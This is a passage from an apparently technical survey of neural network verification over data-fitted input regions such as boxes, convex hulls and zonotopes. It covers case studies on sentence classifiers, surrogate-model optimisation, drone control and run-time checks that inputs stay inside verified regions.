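Small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences, whereas ERAN can verify few or none of the large cubes, which contain many. The boxes around variants score better than the large cubes on both verifiability and generalisability, although the gain in generalisability is tiny on the medical queries.

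Generalisability in this table counts every region, whether or not the verifier proved it, so the share of new variants covered by a proof may be lower than 47.67%. The new variants come from the same sentences as the regions, and mostly from the same kinds of change. The score therefore measures coverage of further rewordings, and gives little evidence about questions that users phrase in unanticipated ways.

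Casadio and colleagues again call the convex hull the ideal shape, but here its generalisability would have been close to zero. Each box surrounds about six or seven points in 30 dimensions, and a hull with so many fewer points than dimensions almost never contains a new point. Computing time would not have been the problem this time, since a verifier needs only seven convex weights for such a hull. The boxes contain new variants only because they are looser than the hull. A hull would need at least 31 points to have any volume in this space, and many more to cover new sentences well.

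### Shape, volume and training

The 2024 study tested whether the boxes around variants were easier to verify because of their size or their shape. For the robot questions, the boxes had an average volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, close to the 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ of the cubes with ε = 0.05, yet Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and only 1.79% of the cubes. The medical boxes had 200 times the volume of the cubes and were still easier to verify. This is good evidence that shape matters, since the network and the verifier were the same.

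The volume of the input regions also matters. When the researchers divided the data into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each, the boxes were at least eight orders of magnitude larger in volume than the cubes with ε = 0.05, and ERAN verified at most 4.08% of the boxes.

Changing the training also helped, and for the robot questions it helped more than changing the shape. One method searches each box during training for the points that the network handles worst, and trains the network to classify them correctly. This raised the share of robot boxes that Marabou verified from 11.69% to 45.12%, and the share of medical boxes from 61.57% to 82.24%. Accuracy on test sentences fell by about one percentage point. With the same training on the cubes with ε = 0.05, Marabou verified almost as many robot boxes (41.93%). Simply adding the variants to the training data had little effect on how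 many robot boxes were verified and made the medical ones harder to verify.

A final comparison held the medical data and the best network fixed and varied the verifier and the shape.

| Verifier | Region | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

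In CORA, replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the number of proofs. Of the experiments described so far, this comes closest to comparing a box with a hull of the same records. Casadio and colleagues left zonotopes out of the tests with Marabou and α,β-CROWN because neither tool accepts them directly, but they could have represented each zonotope as a box by adding a linear layer at the start of the network.

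The choice of verifier made a larger difference. α,β-CROWN proved the property over 88.41% of the boxes, so most of CORA's failures on boxes came from loose bounds rather than real counterexamples. A proof over a box also covers the hull inside it, so replacing the boxes with hulls could have raised α,β-CROWN's rate by at most 11.59 percentage points. The gain might be larger for other networks or for regions that are harder for α,β-CROWN to verify.

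### The embedding gap

A successful proof over encoded sentences can still certify the wrong answer. A verifier works on lists of numbers, most of which do not encode any sentence, and the encoding can place sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

One problem is the data used to build the regions. In later experiments, the researchers asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase each sentence five times. Two people then checked samples of the rephrasings. For the robot questions, one judged that only 78% clearly kept the original label and the other judged that only 70% did, though they often disagreed about which ones. A box or hull built from the rephrasings must include the faulty ones too.

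Removing variants whose encodings differed too much from the original sentence's made the regions smaller. With retrained networks, the share of regions that Marabou verified rose from 15.92% to 21.89% for the robot questions and from 70.61% to 73.47% for the medical queries. Generalisability, counted here as the share of new variants that fall inside verified regions, also rose slightly, to 21.65% and 70.60%, the study's best figures on this measure.

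The choice of encoding had a large effect on how many regions could be verified. When two larger language models replaced Sentence-BERT, Marabou verified at most 25% of the medical regions and 12% of the robot ones. Results from one encoding are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

Casadio and colleagues measured wrong guarantees as the percentage of verified regions that contain at least one sentence from the opposite class. This percentage, which they call the embedding error, was zero for the medical queries and at most 0.09% for the robot questions, or three regions out of 3,400. The test could find only errors that a generated sentence revealed, so the true number may be higher.

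One sentence in those three regions was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". The data set labels the original as negative, but the encoding placed the variant inside a region verified as positive. The network is therefore certain to classify this insult as a question about whether it is a machine. A tighter region might have excluded the sentence, but no verifier could have flagged the error, because the query contains no information about the sentence's meaning.

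## Case studies: engine design, constrained optimisation and drone control

Engineers who optimise over trained networks have found that box limits on the inputs can lead to impossible designs, and some now use a convex hull instead. Their case studies show that a box can mislead in a real problem, but they don't measure how often this happens. The closest case in verification is a drone controller whose requirements relate one input to another.

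### How optimisation resembles verification

To prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit, a verifier looks for the input in the region that makes the output largest. An engineer who uses a network to predict a cost looks for the input that makes the output smallest. Huchette and colleagues describe how linear and mixed-integer optimisation serve both purposes. For a ReLU whose input u lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the usual encoding adds a binary variable z and requires the output v to satisfy

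v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u − L(1 − z), v ≤ Uz.

These conditions force v to equal u if z is 1 and to equal 0 if z is 0. Solvers first let z take fractional values, which gives the triangle relaxation. A region that narrows the range from L to U therefore makes both problems easier.

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, apply the same formulations to engine design and to a standard verification task, finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label. They found provably optimal solutions to small problems with the mixed-integer encoding, but for larger networks they used other formulations that find only local optima. A good local optimum may be enough for engine design, but not for verification, because a worse input may exist elsewhere in the region.

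Verification and design optimisation limit the input region for different reasons. Verification checks the network itself, so a counterexample far from the data is still valid, although the input may never occur in practice. In design optimisation, the network approximates a physical system, and its predictions may be wrong far from the data. Optimisation makes this problem worse because searching for extreme predictions tends to lead to inputs where the errors are large.

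Verification can measure this danger when the equations of the physical system are known. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) take a network that predicts power flows in an electrical grid and bound its largest error over a whole region. They describe the region by linear inequalities, so it could be a convex hull. For grids with 14 to 200 nodes, their bounds were often far tighter than those of the commercial solver Gurobi. The method needs equations that an optimiser can handle, but many engineers use a network because they have only a slow simulation.

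### An engine with negative emissions

Yang and colleagues' engine model replaces a simulation that can take hours for a short drive. The network predicts torque and emissions of nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide from the fuel injection rate, engine speed and compression ratio. The training data came from 64 trips of 25 minutes each, with one observation per second, for a total of 96,000 observations.

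The task was to minimise an engine's emissions over a 25-minute trip while providing at least a prescribed torque in every second. The quantities to choose were one compression ratio for the whole trip and the fuel and speed for each second, 3,001 in total. The problem contains 1,500 copies of the network, one per second.

In an early version, the optimiser found an engine with negative emissions. Yang and colleagues then compared box constraints, set by the smallest and largest training values, with convex hull constraints. For a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, the box solution lay in an area with no training data and again had negative emissions. With the hull constraints, the solutions resembled the recorded drives.

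The error came from the combination of fuel and speed, which the box permitted because each value was normal on its own. Requiring the predicted emissions to be non-negative would not have solved the problem, because the optimiser could then have returned a design with predicted emissions of zero, which is hardly more credible.

In verification terms, the optimiser had found a counterexample to the property that predicted emissions are never negative. The better results with the hull do not prove that this property holds throughout the hull. The torque requirement also restricted the search, so the optimiser did not need to check inputs that gave too little torque.

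In a five-layer version of the network, predicted nitrogen oxide rises and falls irregularly across the box, which makes the minimum hard to find. Yang and colleagues observe that restricting the search to the hull, which covers only a sliver of the box, also makes the problem somewhat closer to convex.

The hull constraints apply in every second, so the way an analyst writes them affects the size of the problem. With one convex weight per record, 1,500 copies of the hull would need 144 million weights. The network has only three inputs, so the hull's facets are easy to compute, and an analyst can instead use the same short list of inequalities for every second.

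Yang and colleagues also point out that the hull rules out settings far from the data, where the real engine may perform best. To find such settings, they suggest optimising over the network, simulating the result, adding it to the data and repeating. A verification team could similarly use a simulation to check whether the system can reach counterexamples outside the hull.

### The hull as a trust region

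Maragno and colleagues tested the hull on a problem where they could measure the errors. They looked for the cheapest food basket that meets nutritional requirements and that a trained model predicts people will find acceptable. Each basket specifies the amounts of 25 foods, and a known formula gives its true palatability from 0 to 1. The training data contained 121,589 baskets.

They solved the problem for 100 sets of prices, with and without the hull as a trust region (the set of inputs where they trust the model's predictions). The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted palatability, first on ordinary validation data and then on the baskets the optimiser chose. The last two columns give the average solution time in seconds.

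| Model | Error, validation | Error, no hull | Error, hull | Time, no hull | Time, hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 7.5 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 30.1 |
| Boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.51 | 60.0 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 14.9 | 28.4 |

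Without the hull, the neural network's error was 55 times its validation error, or typically about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the hull, the error matched the validation error, but the solution time roughly doubled. For the other models, the solution time rose more than 100-fold because their original problems were so easy to solve.

This is good evidence that optimisers exploit a model's errors outside the data, but weaker evidence for choosing a hull over a box, because the runs without the hull had no limits based on the data. A box around the recorded baskets might have removed part of the error with much less computation.

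In their second application, the design of chemotherapy treatments, the hull enforces rules that a box cannot. For each of 28 drugs, the model has a variable that is 1 if the treatment includes the drug and 0 if not, and variables for the average and maximum dose. A box would allow a positive dose of a drug that the treatment does not include. The hull does not, because each point in it is a weighted average of the records. If the point has a 0 for a drug, every record with positive weight also has a 0 for that drug, so its doses are 0 in those records and in the average. By the same reasoning, the hull permits only combinations of drugs that some earlier trial had used.

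Maragno and colleagues recommend including context, such as the patients' characteristics, in the hull, since a treatment may be familiar in general but new for a particular group. They could not do so here because the context included the year of the study, and every new study falls outside the range of past years. The same problem would arise for any verified region with an input that drifts over time.

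They also tested a hull extended by a distance ε. They describe this as adding balls around the data points, but their formula allows any point within ε of the hull. The test used a decision tree as the model and 200 sets of prices. Costs fell as ε grew, and true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25, so the model remained usable slightly outside the hull.

Dividing the baskets into clusters, each with its own hull, saved time. With 50 clusters solved in parallel, optimisation with boosted trees took 89.2% less time than with a single hull, and the baskets cost less than 0.25% more on average.

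### Column selection

A hull of many records adds many convex weights to the problem, but most are zero at the solution. Maragno and colleagues' column selection finds the records with nonzero weights without including the rest in the problem. The name comes from the constraint matrix, in which each record is a column.

To illustrate the method, suppose an engineer wants the largest value of x₁ − x₂ in the convex hull of the pump records (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 2), with the speed x₁ at least 3.

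1. Start with a few records, here (0, 0) and (4, 4). On the line between them x₁ − x₂ is always 0, so the best value is 0. The solver also returns a multiplier for the condition x₁ ≥ 3, which is 0 because the condition does not limit the result.
2. Evaluate x₁ − x₂ at the records left out. It is 1 at (2, 1), which is above 0, so add that record.
3. Solve the problem again over the three records. The best value is now 0.5, at (3, 2.5), and the multiplier is ½.
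4. Evaluate (x₁ − x₂) + ½(x₁ − 3) at the remaining records. It is −2 at (1, 2) and −0.5 at (2, 2). Neither exceeds 0.5, so the method stops.

The answer is exact for the whole hull. The last expression is at most 0.5 at every record and therefore at every average of records. It is also at least x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is at least 3.

Each round needs one small optimisation and one pass through the data. Maragno and colleagues prove that the record with the best value in each pass is a corner of the full hull, so the method never adds an interior point. They tested it on artificial problems with 5 to 20 variables and 500 to 500,000 records, starting from 100 records and adding one per round. The solution time stayed nearly constant as the data grew, and was well below the time needed when all records were included.

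The method requires a convex problem, and a problem with a ReLU network in it is not convex. A solver can still use the method by dividing the problem into cases that are each a linear program. The method can also be used on the linear programs that star-set verifiers solve, although Maragno and colleagues did not test this.

### Other ways to keep a search near the data

A convex hull includes the empty space between records, which several other boundaries can leave out. One option is a one-class classifier, which learns to separate a set of examples from everything else. Maragno and colleagues cite versions for optimisation that use decision trees, genetic programming, or ellipsoids drawn around clusters. Schweidtmann and co-workers used a one-class support vector machine, which followed curved data much better than the hull did, but its curved boundary does not fit the linear format that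 most verifiers use.

An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. It is an ensemble of decision trees, so a mixed-integer solver can represent it with one binary variable per leaf, though the number of leaves may make the problem slow to solve. Schweidtmann and co-workers used persistent homology to look for holes and clusters. An analyst would use it to decide whether a single hull is adequate, since it does not supply a boundary.

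Another approach leaves the input region unchanged and allows for errors in the model. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) require the constraint to hold throughout an interval around each prediction. One model, h, predicts the outcome, and a second, u, predicts the size of h's error. For each calibration record, they divide the actual error by u. They then choose a number q that is at least as large as about 90% of these ratios. They accept a design x only if every value between h(x) − q·u(x) and h(x) + q·u(x) satisfies the constraint.

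The stated guarantee is that an accepted design satisfies the true constraint with probability at least 90%. Calibration alone does not ensure this, because it only limits the share of bad designs that the test accepts, and most accepted designs could still be bad. Suppose 99% of possible designs are bad and the test accepts 10% of those. Even if the test accepted every good design, more than 90% of the accepted designs would be bad.

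Ovalle and colleagues close this gap by assuming that, among truly good designs and among bad ones, acceptance is independent of whether a design's interval contains the true value. This is a strong assumption because, with exact measurements, the test can accept a bad design only if the interval misses the true value, so the two events are closely linked for bad designs. They call the assumption reasonable in their setting but acknowledge that it could fail if the accepted designs come mainly from areas where the intervals are unreliable.

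The method worked well in their experiments, one of which was the design of a chemical reactor with five inputs, using 1,000 simulated records and 100 sets of costs. With each of the four types of model tested, at least 90% of the chosen designs met the true requirement. A single model without intervals never reached 90%. Ensembles of up to 50 models, an alternative that Maragno and colleagues had proposed, came close only with neural networks. The intervals worsened the objective by about 7% on average, but the solver was about 100 times faster than with the ensembles.

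The other experiment used Maragno and colleagues' food baskets, and only the intervals reached 90%. Ovalle and colleagues judged these results with another neural network trained on 5,000 baskets, so that network's errors affect the percentages. Their main comparisons do not include a hull, so they do not show how the two approaches compare on the same problem.

| Method | What it promises | Main limitation |
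|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Contains every record and every average of records | Includes gaps between records |
| One-class classifier | Can follow curves and leave out gaps | May exclude some records |
| Isolation forest | Leaves out points that are easy to separate from the data | Needs many binary variables |
| Conformal intervals | The true constraint holds with a chosen probability | Relies on the independence assumption |

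In verification, conformal intervals serve a different purpose from the boundaries. They describe how far a prediction may be from reality, whereas a proof about a controller concerns the network's own output, which the verifier can calculate exactly.

### A gliding drone

The case study closest to verification with a convex hull is *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025). It concerns a neural network that controls a small drone modelled on the winged seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, the Javan cucumber. The drone is meant to glide along the line y = −x, where x is the distance flown and y the height. The network receives x, y, two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and steers by moving the drone's centre of mass. It learned from 216 records, 24 from each of nine simulated flights under a conventional controller.

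Ideally, a proof would show that the drone comes close to the line from any starting state and stays there. No available tool could produce such a proof, so Kessler and colleagues split the task. They used Marabou, through the specification language Vehicle, to check the network's individual commands, and CORA to check the flight as a whole.

Marabou had to check two requirements: that the network steers down whenever the drone is at least y* above the line (x + y ≥ y*), and that it steers up whenever the drone is at least y* below. The verified region was the box around the training data, restricted by one such linear condition. Marabou accepts a condition of this kind, but Kessler and colleagues note that not every similar verifier does.

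A smaller y* means a stronger guarantee. For an ordinarily trained network, the first proof succeeded only at y* = 46 metres. Training against worst-case inputs lowered this to 30, and two networks trained to satisfy the requirements needed 30 and 27. The second proof needed y* = 42 for every network. Kessler and colleagues call regions this wide useless in practice.

Some of these proofs probably cover no inputs. Flinkow and colleagues, who studied the same drone, list x as ranging from 0.48 to 41.71 metres and y from −41.68 to 4.20 metres. Within these ranges, the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. The thresholds 46 and 42 are the next whole numbers. If both studies used the same ranges, Marabou proved the second requirement only at thresholds that no input could reach.

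The box causes much of this difficulty. Its corner furthest above the line represents a drone that has flown 42 metres without losing height, which a glider cannot do in still air. No point in the hull of the records is further from the line than the furthest record. The original controller kept the drone fairly close to the line, so that record is probably a few metres away. The hull would exclude the impossible positions and allow a test of useful thresholds such as 2 metres, though the proof might still fail. It would add only 216 convex weights to the Marabou query, one for each record.

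Kessler and colleagues also drew a very small cube around each training record, with ε = 0.001 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. When they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01, Marabou verified 17.0% of the cubes for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the one trained against worst-case inputs.

CORA calculated all positions the drone could reach in 20 seconds. It showed that the drone always finished within 2 metres of the line when using the network trained against worst-case inputs, but could not show this for the ordinary network. The starting region was only a line segment, with the height between 1.43 and 4.29 metres and the other five values fixed. Varying more of these values made the calculated sets grow until the program crashed. Even with the small starting region, some runs took more than eight hours.

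### What the drone's training lost by using boxes

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks to satisfy similar requirements by searching a region for violations and correcting the network there. Their method needs constant limits for each input, so it cannot use the condition x + y ≥ 2. Instead, they use the value of x from a training record to set the limit on y. For a record with x = 10, "far above the line" becomes y ≥ −8.

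As defined, this requirement still lets the x of the input being tested vary over its full range, so the box contains the position x = 1, y = −8, which is 7 metres below the line. Training penalises the network there for not steering the drone further down, when it should steer the drone up.

The training raised the share of worst-case test inputs that met the first requirement from 34.38% to 98.44%, but it also raised the typical prediction error from about 3% of the output's range to about 6%. The test used the same boxes as the training, and it only searched for violations, so it did not prove that none exist. Kessler and colleagues' proofs for networks trained this way succeeded only at thresholds of 27 and 30 metres, although the target was 2 metres.

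Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that a box cannot express the original condition, and mention the convex hull as an alternative that is more accurate but takes more computation. This condition does not need a hull. If the analyst replaces the input y with e = x + y, the requirement applies when e ≥ 2, a constant limit that a box can express. A linear layer can then compute y = e − x and pass the original inputs to the network. The training method could search a box in x and e, and every input in it would satisfy the original condition.

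## Case studies: checking at run time that inputs stay in the verified region

A proof over a region fitted to data applies to a running system only while its inputs stay in that region. The system therefore needs a run-time check, which tests each input before the network's output takes effect, and a fallback for inputs that fail. Most checks researchers have built use boxes, usually around the network's internal values rather than its inputs.

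### Assume-guarantee reasoning

This arrangement is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) state its simplest rule for a two-part system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. If the first part satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the second part always makes A hold, then the whole system satisfies P.

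For a network f verified over a region X, the assumption is that the input lies in X. Nobody can prove that the world will supply only such inputs, but a check can ensure that the network acts only on them. The system's output is then

f(x) if x is in X, and b(x) otherwise,

where b is the fallback, such as a conventional controller or an emergency stop. The output satisfies P for every input if f satisfies P throughout X and b satisfies P everywhere else. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so a safe fallback may be harder to design than the check.

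Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the rule to an aircraft that taxis along a centre line. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The network was too large to verify, so they analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion without it, and computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. A run-time check can then detect any other sequence. In the coarsest version, the check has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99.

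They also used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network would break the assumption. For both a more accurate and a less accurate network, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the running time grew. The same happens with any check that has a constant alarm rate. If each input independently has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in 1,000 inputs is 63%. The fallback must therefore be good enough for regular use.

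### A driving network verified from a late layer

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019; published 2020) uses a region fitted to data in this way. It examines a network from the carmaker Audi that reads a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

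The network was too large to verify directly, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels. To express that condition, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise a right bend from the values at a late hidden layer. The verifier then had to analyse only the layers after that one, looking for hidden-layer values that the classifier labels as a right bend and that lead to a forbidden output.

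Two lemmas justify ignoring the earlier layers, provided the classifier is always correct:

- Lemma 1 says that the network is safe if no values at the late layer, however strange, produce both a right bend and a forbidden output. This is true because every image produces some set of values there.
- Lemma 2 says that it is enough to search a smaller set, provided this set contains all the values that any possible input can produce. Bound propagation through the earlier layers can supply such a set.

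The set in Lemma 2 can still be too large for a proof, because it allows for images of pure noise. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced it with a region around the values that the training images produced. A new image may produce values outside this region, so the proof holds only while the values stay inside it, and the car needed a run-time check that they do.

Cheng and colleagues first recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron, which gives a box. They found that a box was often too loose for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next, which gives a template polytope. For a layer with five neurons, this means 10 limits on single values and 8 on differences. In the published version, they note that a single instruction computes all the differences, which makes them easy to check while the car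 is driving. But neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order, so the strongest relationships may be between neurons that are not neighbours. Limits on every pair would capture these relationships, but would require 20 limits on differences instead of 8.

Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend, as long as the late-layer values stay in the region. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and suspected a flaw in the network. A failed proof is hard to interpret because the verifier's counterexample is a set of late-layer values that perhaps no image can produce. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for the check.

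### What the late layer leaves out

Starting the proof at a late layer replaces up to millions of pixels with far fewer features and leaves out most of the network. The region can also fit the images better than a convex hull of pixels could. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a ReLU network, the inputs whose hidden values lie in a box form a union of polytopes. The number of polytopes can double with each monitored neuron whose range includes zero, so the region can follow curved data.

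Leaving the earlier layers out of the proof does not weaken the guarantee if the property concerns only the output, such as a limit on the steering angle. The check uses the values those layers computed for each image, so the proof covers every image that passes.

The proof of a property that also involves the content of the image depends on the extra classifier. If 1% of images show a right bend that the classifier misses, the proof does not cover those images. For some properties, no useful classifier was possible. Cheng and colleagues' classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that the steering task did not need.

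The proof also does not guarantee that the earlier layers respond sensibly to small changes in an image. A little glare could move the late-layer values out of the region and raise an alarm, or move them to another point inside it without raising one.

### The cost of each check

The check runs on every input, so the computation it needs matters more than the computation needed to build the region once. The table compares the work for d monitored values. The last column assumes 40 neurons and 6,000 records, which is about the number of records in one class of the MNIST digits.

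| Region | Work per input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d comparisons | 80 comparisons |
| Box with differences between neighbours | d − 1 subtractions, 4d − 2 comparisons | 39 subtractions, 158 comparisons |
| Octagon | 2d² comparisons | 3,200 comparisons |
| Template polytope with m directions | m inner products of length d | 40,000 multiplications for m = 1,000 |
| Exact hull of N records | A linear program with N weights | 6,000 weights, 41 equations |

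The time available depends on the system. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives the example of a driving system that processes ten images per second, which leaves 0.1 seconds for each. The first four checks take far less than that. The linear program might take longer, since the solver timings reported earlier reached 0.22 seconds for a smaller problem. A system can skip the linear program for clearly abnormal inputs by checking the box first, because any input outside the box is also outside the hull. If the hull has few sides, checking its inequalities is faster still.

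Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, compared boxes with octagons on MNIST. Monitoring four layers with boxes took 2 seconds for the 10,000 test images, and monitoring one layer with octagons took 121 seconds. The boxes also detected more unfamiliar images and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison favours the boxes because they had three extra layers, but it shows that monitoring more layers can be a better use of computing time than using a tighter shape.

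### False alarms

Henzinger and colleagues build a separate set of boxes for each class. They run the training images through the network, cluster the hidden values of those it classifies correctly and draw a box around each cluster. At run time, the check accepts a classification only if the hidden values fall in one of the boxes for the predicted class. To test the check, they trained networks on some classes in a data set and treated images from the rest as unfamiliar.

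Such a check never rejects a training image, but it can reject new images of familiar classes. Henzinger and colleagues reduced these false alarms by enlarging the boxes. On MNIST, with five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, enlarging them by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images. Extending the boxes to include the test images of familiar classes necessarily removed the false alarms too, and often barely reduced the detection of unfamiliar images.

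An earlier check shows a possible drawback of enlarging a region. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which ReLUs in a late layer were active for each training image. Their check raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern of the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons. The table gives the whole numbers of images, out of 10,000 digits and 240 stop signs, that match their percentages.

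| Differences allowed | Digits: alarms | Digits: misclassified among these | Stop signs: alarms | Stop signs: misclassified among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | – | – | 11 | 6 |

The network misclassified 119 digits. Allowing two differences cut the false alarms from 684 to 41, but it also cut the share of misclassified digits that raised an alarm from 69% to 16%. For stop signs, the larger region was clearly better, since it removed most of the false alarms and missed only two of the eight errors that the smaller region detected.

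*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates the margin instead of setting it by trial and error. For each training input, it uses bound propagation to compute the range of values the monitored neurons can take if the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changes by at most Δ. It then enlarges the region to include all these values, so no input within Δ of a training input can raise an alarm.

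Cheng tested the method on a network that guides a vehicle around a laboratory track. The share of normal images that raised an alarm fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, construction sites and ice on the track stayed about the same. At ten images per second, this reduces false alarms from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. Cheng also found that some checks with no false alarms rarely gave any warning.

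An alarm on a valid input is also a reason to add that input to the data. Boxes are easy to enlarge, but the old proof does not cover the enlarged box, so the verifier has to run again before the system uses it. A rise in the number of alarms can mean that operating conditions have changed. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest treating such a rise as a sign that the network needs updating.

### Tighter regions prove more and reject more

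Tightening a region can make more properties hold over it, never fewer, but it can also make the check reject more inputs, never fewer. For example, adding limits on pairwise differences to a box can make a proof succeed, but it can also lower coverage.

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on alarms with a language model fine-tuned on medical exam questions. Their check should accept rephrased medical questions and reject questions on other subjects. They took internal values from the model for each training question, grouped them into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and extended each side by a multiple of the standard deviation in that direction. The table gives the percentage of questions rejected, so low figures are better in the first column and high figures are better in the others.

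| Region | Rephrased medical | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, margin 0.2 | 64.4 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 99 |
| Boxes, margin 0.4 | 45.4 | 70 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 94 |
| Boxes, margin 0.8 | 16 | 39 | 53 | 52 | 68 | 68 |
| Boxes, margin 1 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 55 | 54 |
| One ellipsoid | 6 | 24 | 52 | 35 | 81 | 97 |
| Boxes, after extra training | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
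| One ellipsoid, after extra training | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |

The tightest boxes rejected nearly all the foreign questions but also almost two thirds of the valid ones. With ordinary training, the boxes were no better than a single ellipsoid. After the extra training, which penalised the model for giving a question and its rephrasing different internal values, the boxes did better than the ellipsoid on four of the five subjects, with fewer false alarms. Each subject had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, and anatomy is a strange choice of foreign subject for a medical model.

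The results suggest that training can reduce the false alarms that come with a tighter region. If valid inputs lie close together at the monitored layer, a small region can cover them. Wu and colleagues did not run a verifier, so they did not measure how much a smaller region would help a proof.

### Comparing shapes on images

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared boxes with other regions on standard image collections. They used many small boxes for each class and scored each image by the number of box limits it broke. The table gives the percentage of ordinary images that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign images. "Distant" images come from very different collections, such as textures, and "similar" images resemble the training images.

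| Region | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | ImageNet, distant | ImageNet, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoids | 32.2 | 49.9 | 62.9 | 85.5 |
| Adjusted ellipsoids | 25.4 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 65.0 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 24.3 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| Boxes | 20.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 71.9 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 20.1 | 34.0 | 22.4 | 66.2 |

Boxes do well here for such a simple shape, but every method raises far too many false alarms at this setting. At ten images per second, a 20% false-alarm rate means two every second. A system that needs few false alarms would have to accept many more foreign images.

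These scores are hard to combine with a proof, because a proof over the boxes covers only images that break no limits. If the check tolerates three broken limits, the verifier must cover every box with any three of its limits removed, a much larger region. Yahiaoui and colleagues also rescale the features of each image by their overall size, which gives the region curved boundaries.

*p-DkNN* (2022) computes the convex hull of the predicted class and rejects an input if its distance from the hull exceeds a calibrated threshold. The check needs some tolerance when there are many features, because almost no new image falls inside the exact hull. A proof would then have to cover the hull extended by the threshold distance.

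Tighter shapes reduce false alarms in monitors for systems with inexact sensors. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) and *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) use zonotopes to describe the states such a system could be in. The monitor gives a warning if any state in the set is dangerous, so a looser set leads to more warnings. A looser set has the opposite effect in a check on a verified region, because there the set contains the accepted inputs.

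### Abnormal inputs inside the region

An input can pass the check and still be abnormal, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge for boxes. Values inside a box may come from an unfamiliar kind of image, although values outside every box do differ from all those recorded in training.

The proof also covers abnormal inputs that pass the check. If the verifier has shown that the steering angle stays within a limit throughout the region, the limit holds for an abnormal image in that region too. This is enough when the property captures everything that matters for safety, but most properties are much weaker than correctness, and a steering angle within the limit can still take the car off the road.

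Another reply is to use a tighter region, such as a convex hull or the separate boxes around clusters that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe. A tighter region excludes some abnormal combinations of individually normal values, but it can cause more false alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second detector in parallel. The network's own confidence is a poor choice for this detector. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability above 95%. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining their boxes with a confidence threshold but found no combination that worked better.

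A check that accepts only images near the hull of the training images could favour images altered by an attacker over genuine ones. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that ordinary test images lie outside this hull, while common attack methods move images towards it. An image inside or very close to the hull may therefore be suspicious, especially if it is also close to the boundary between two classes. The paper adds that an attacker might be able to design images that show neither sign.

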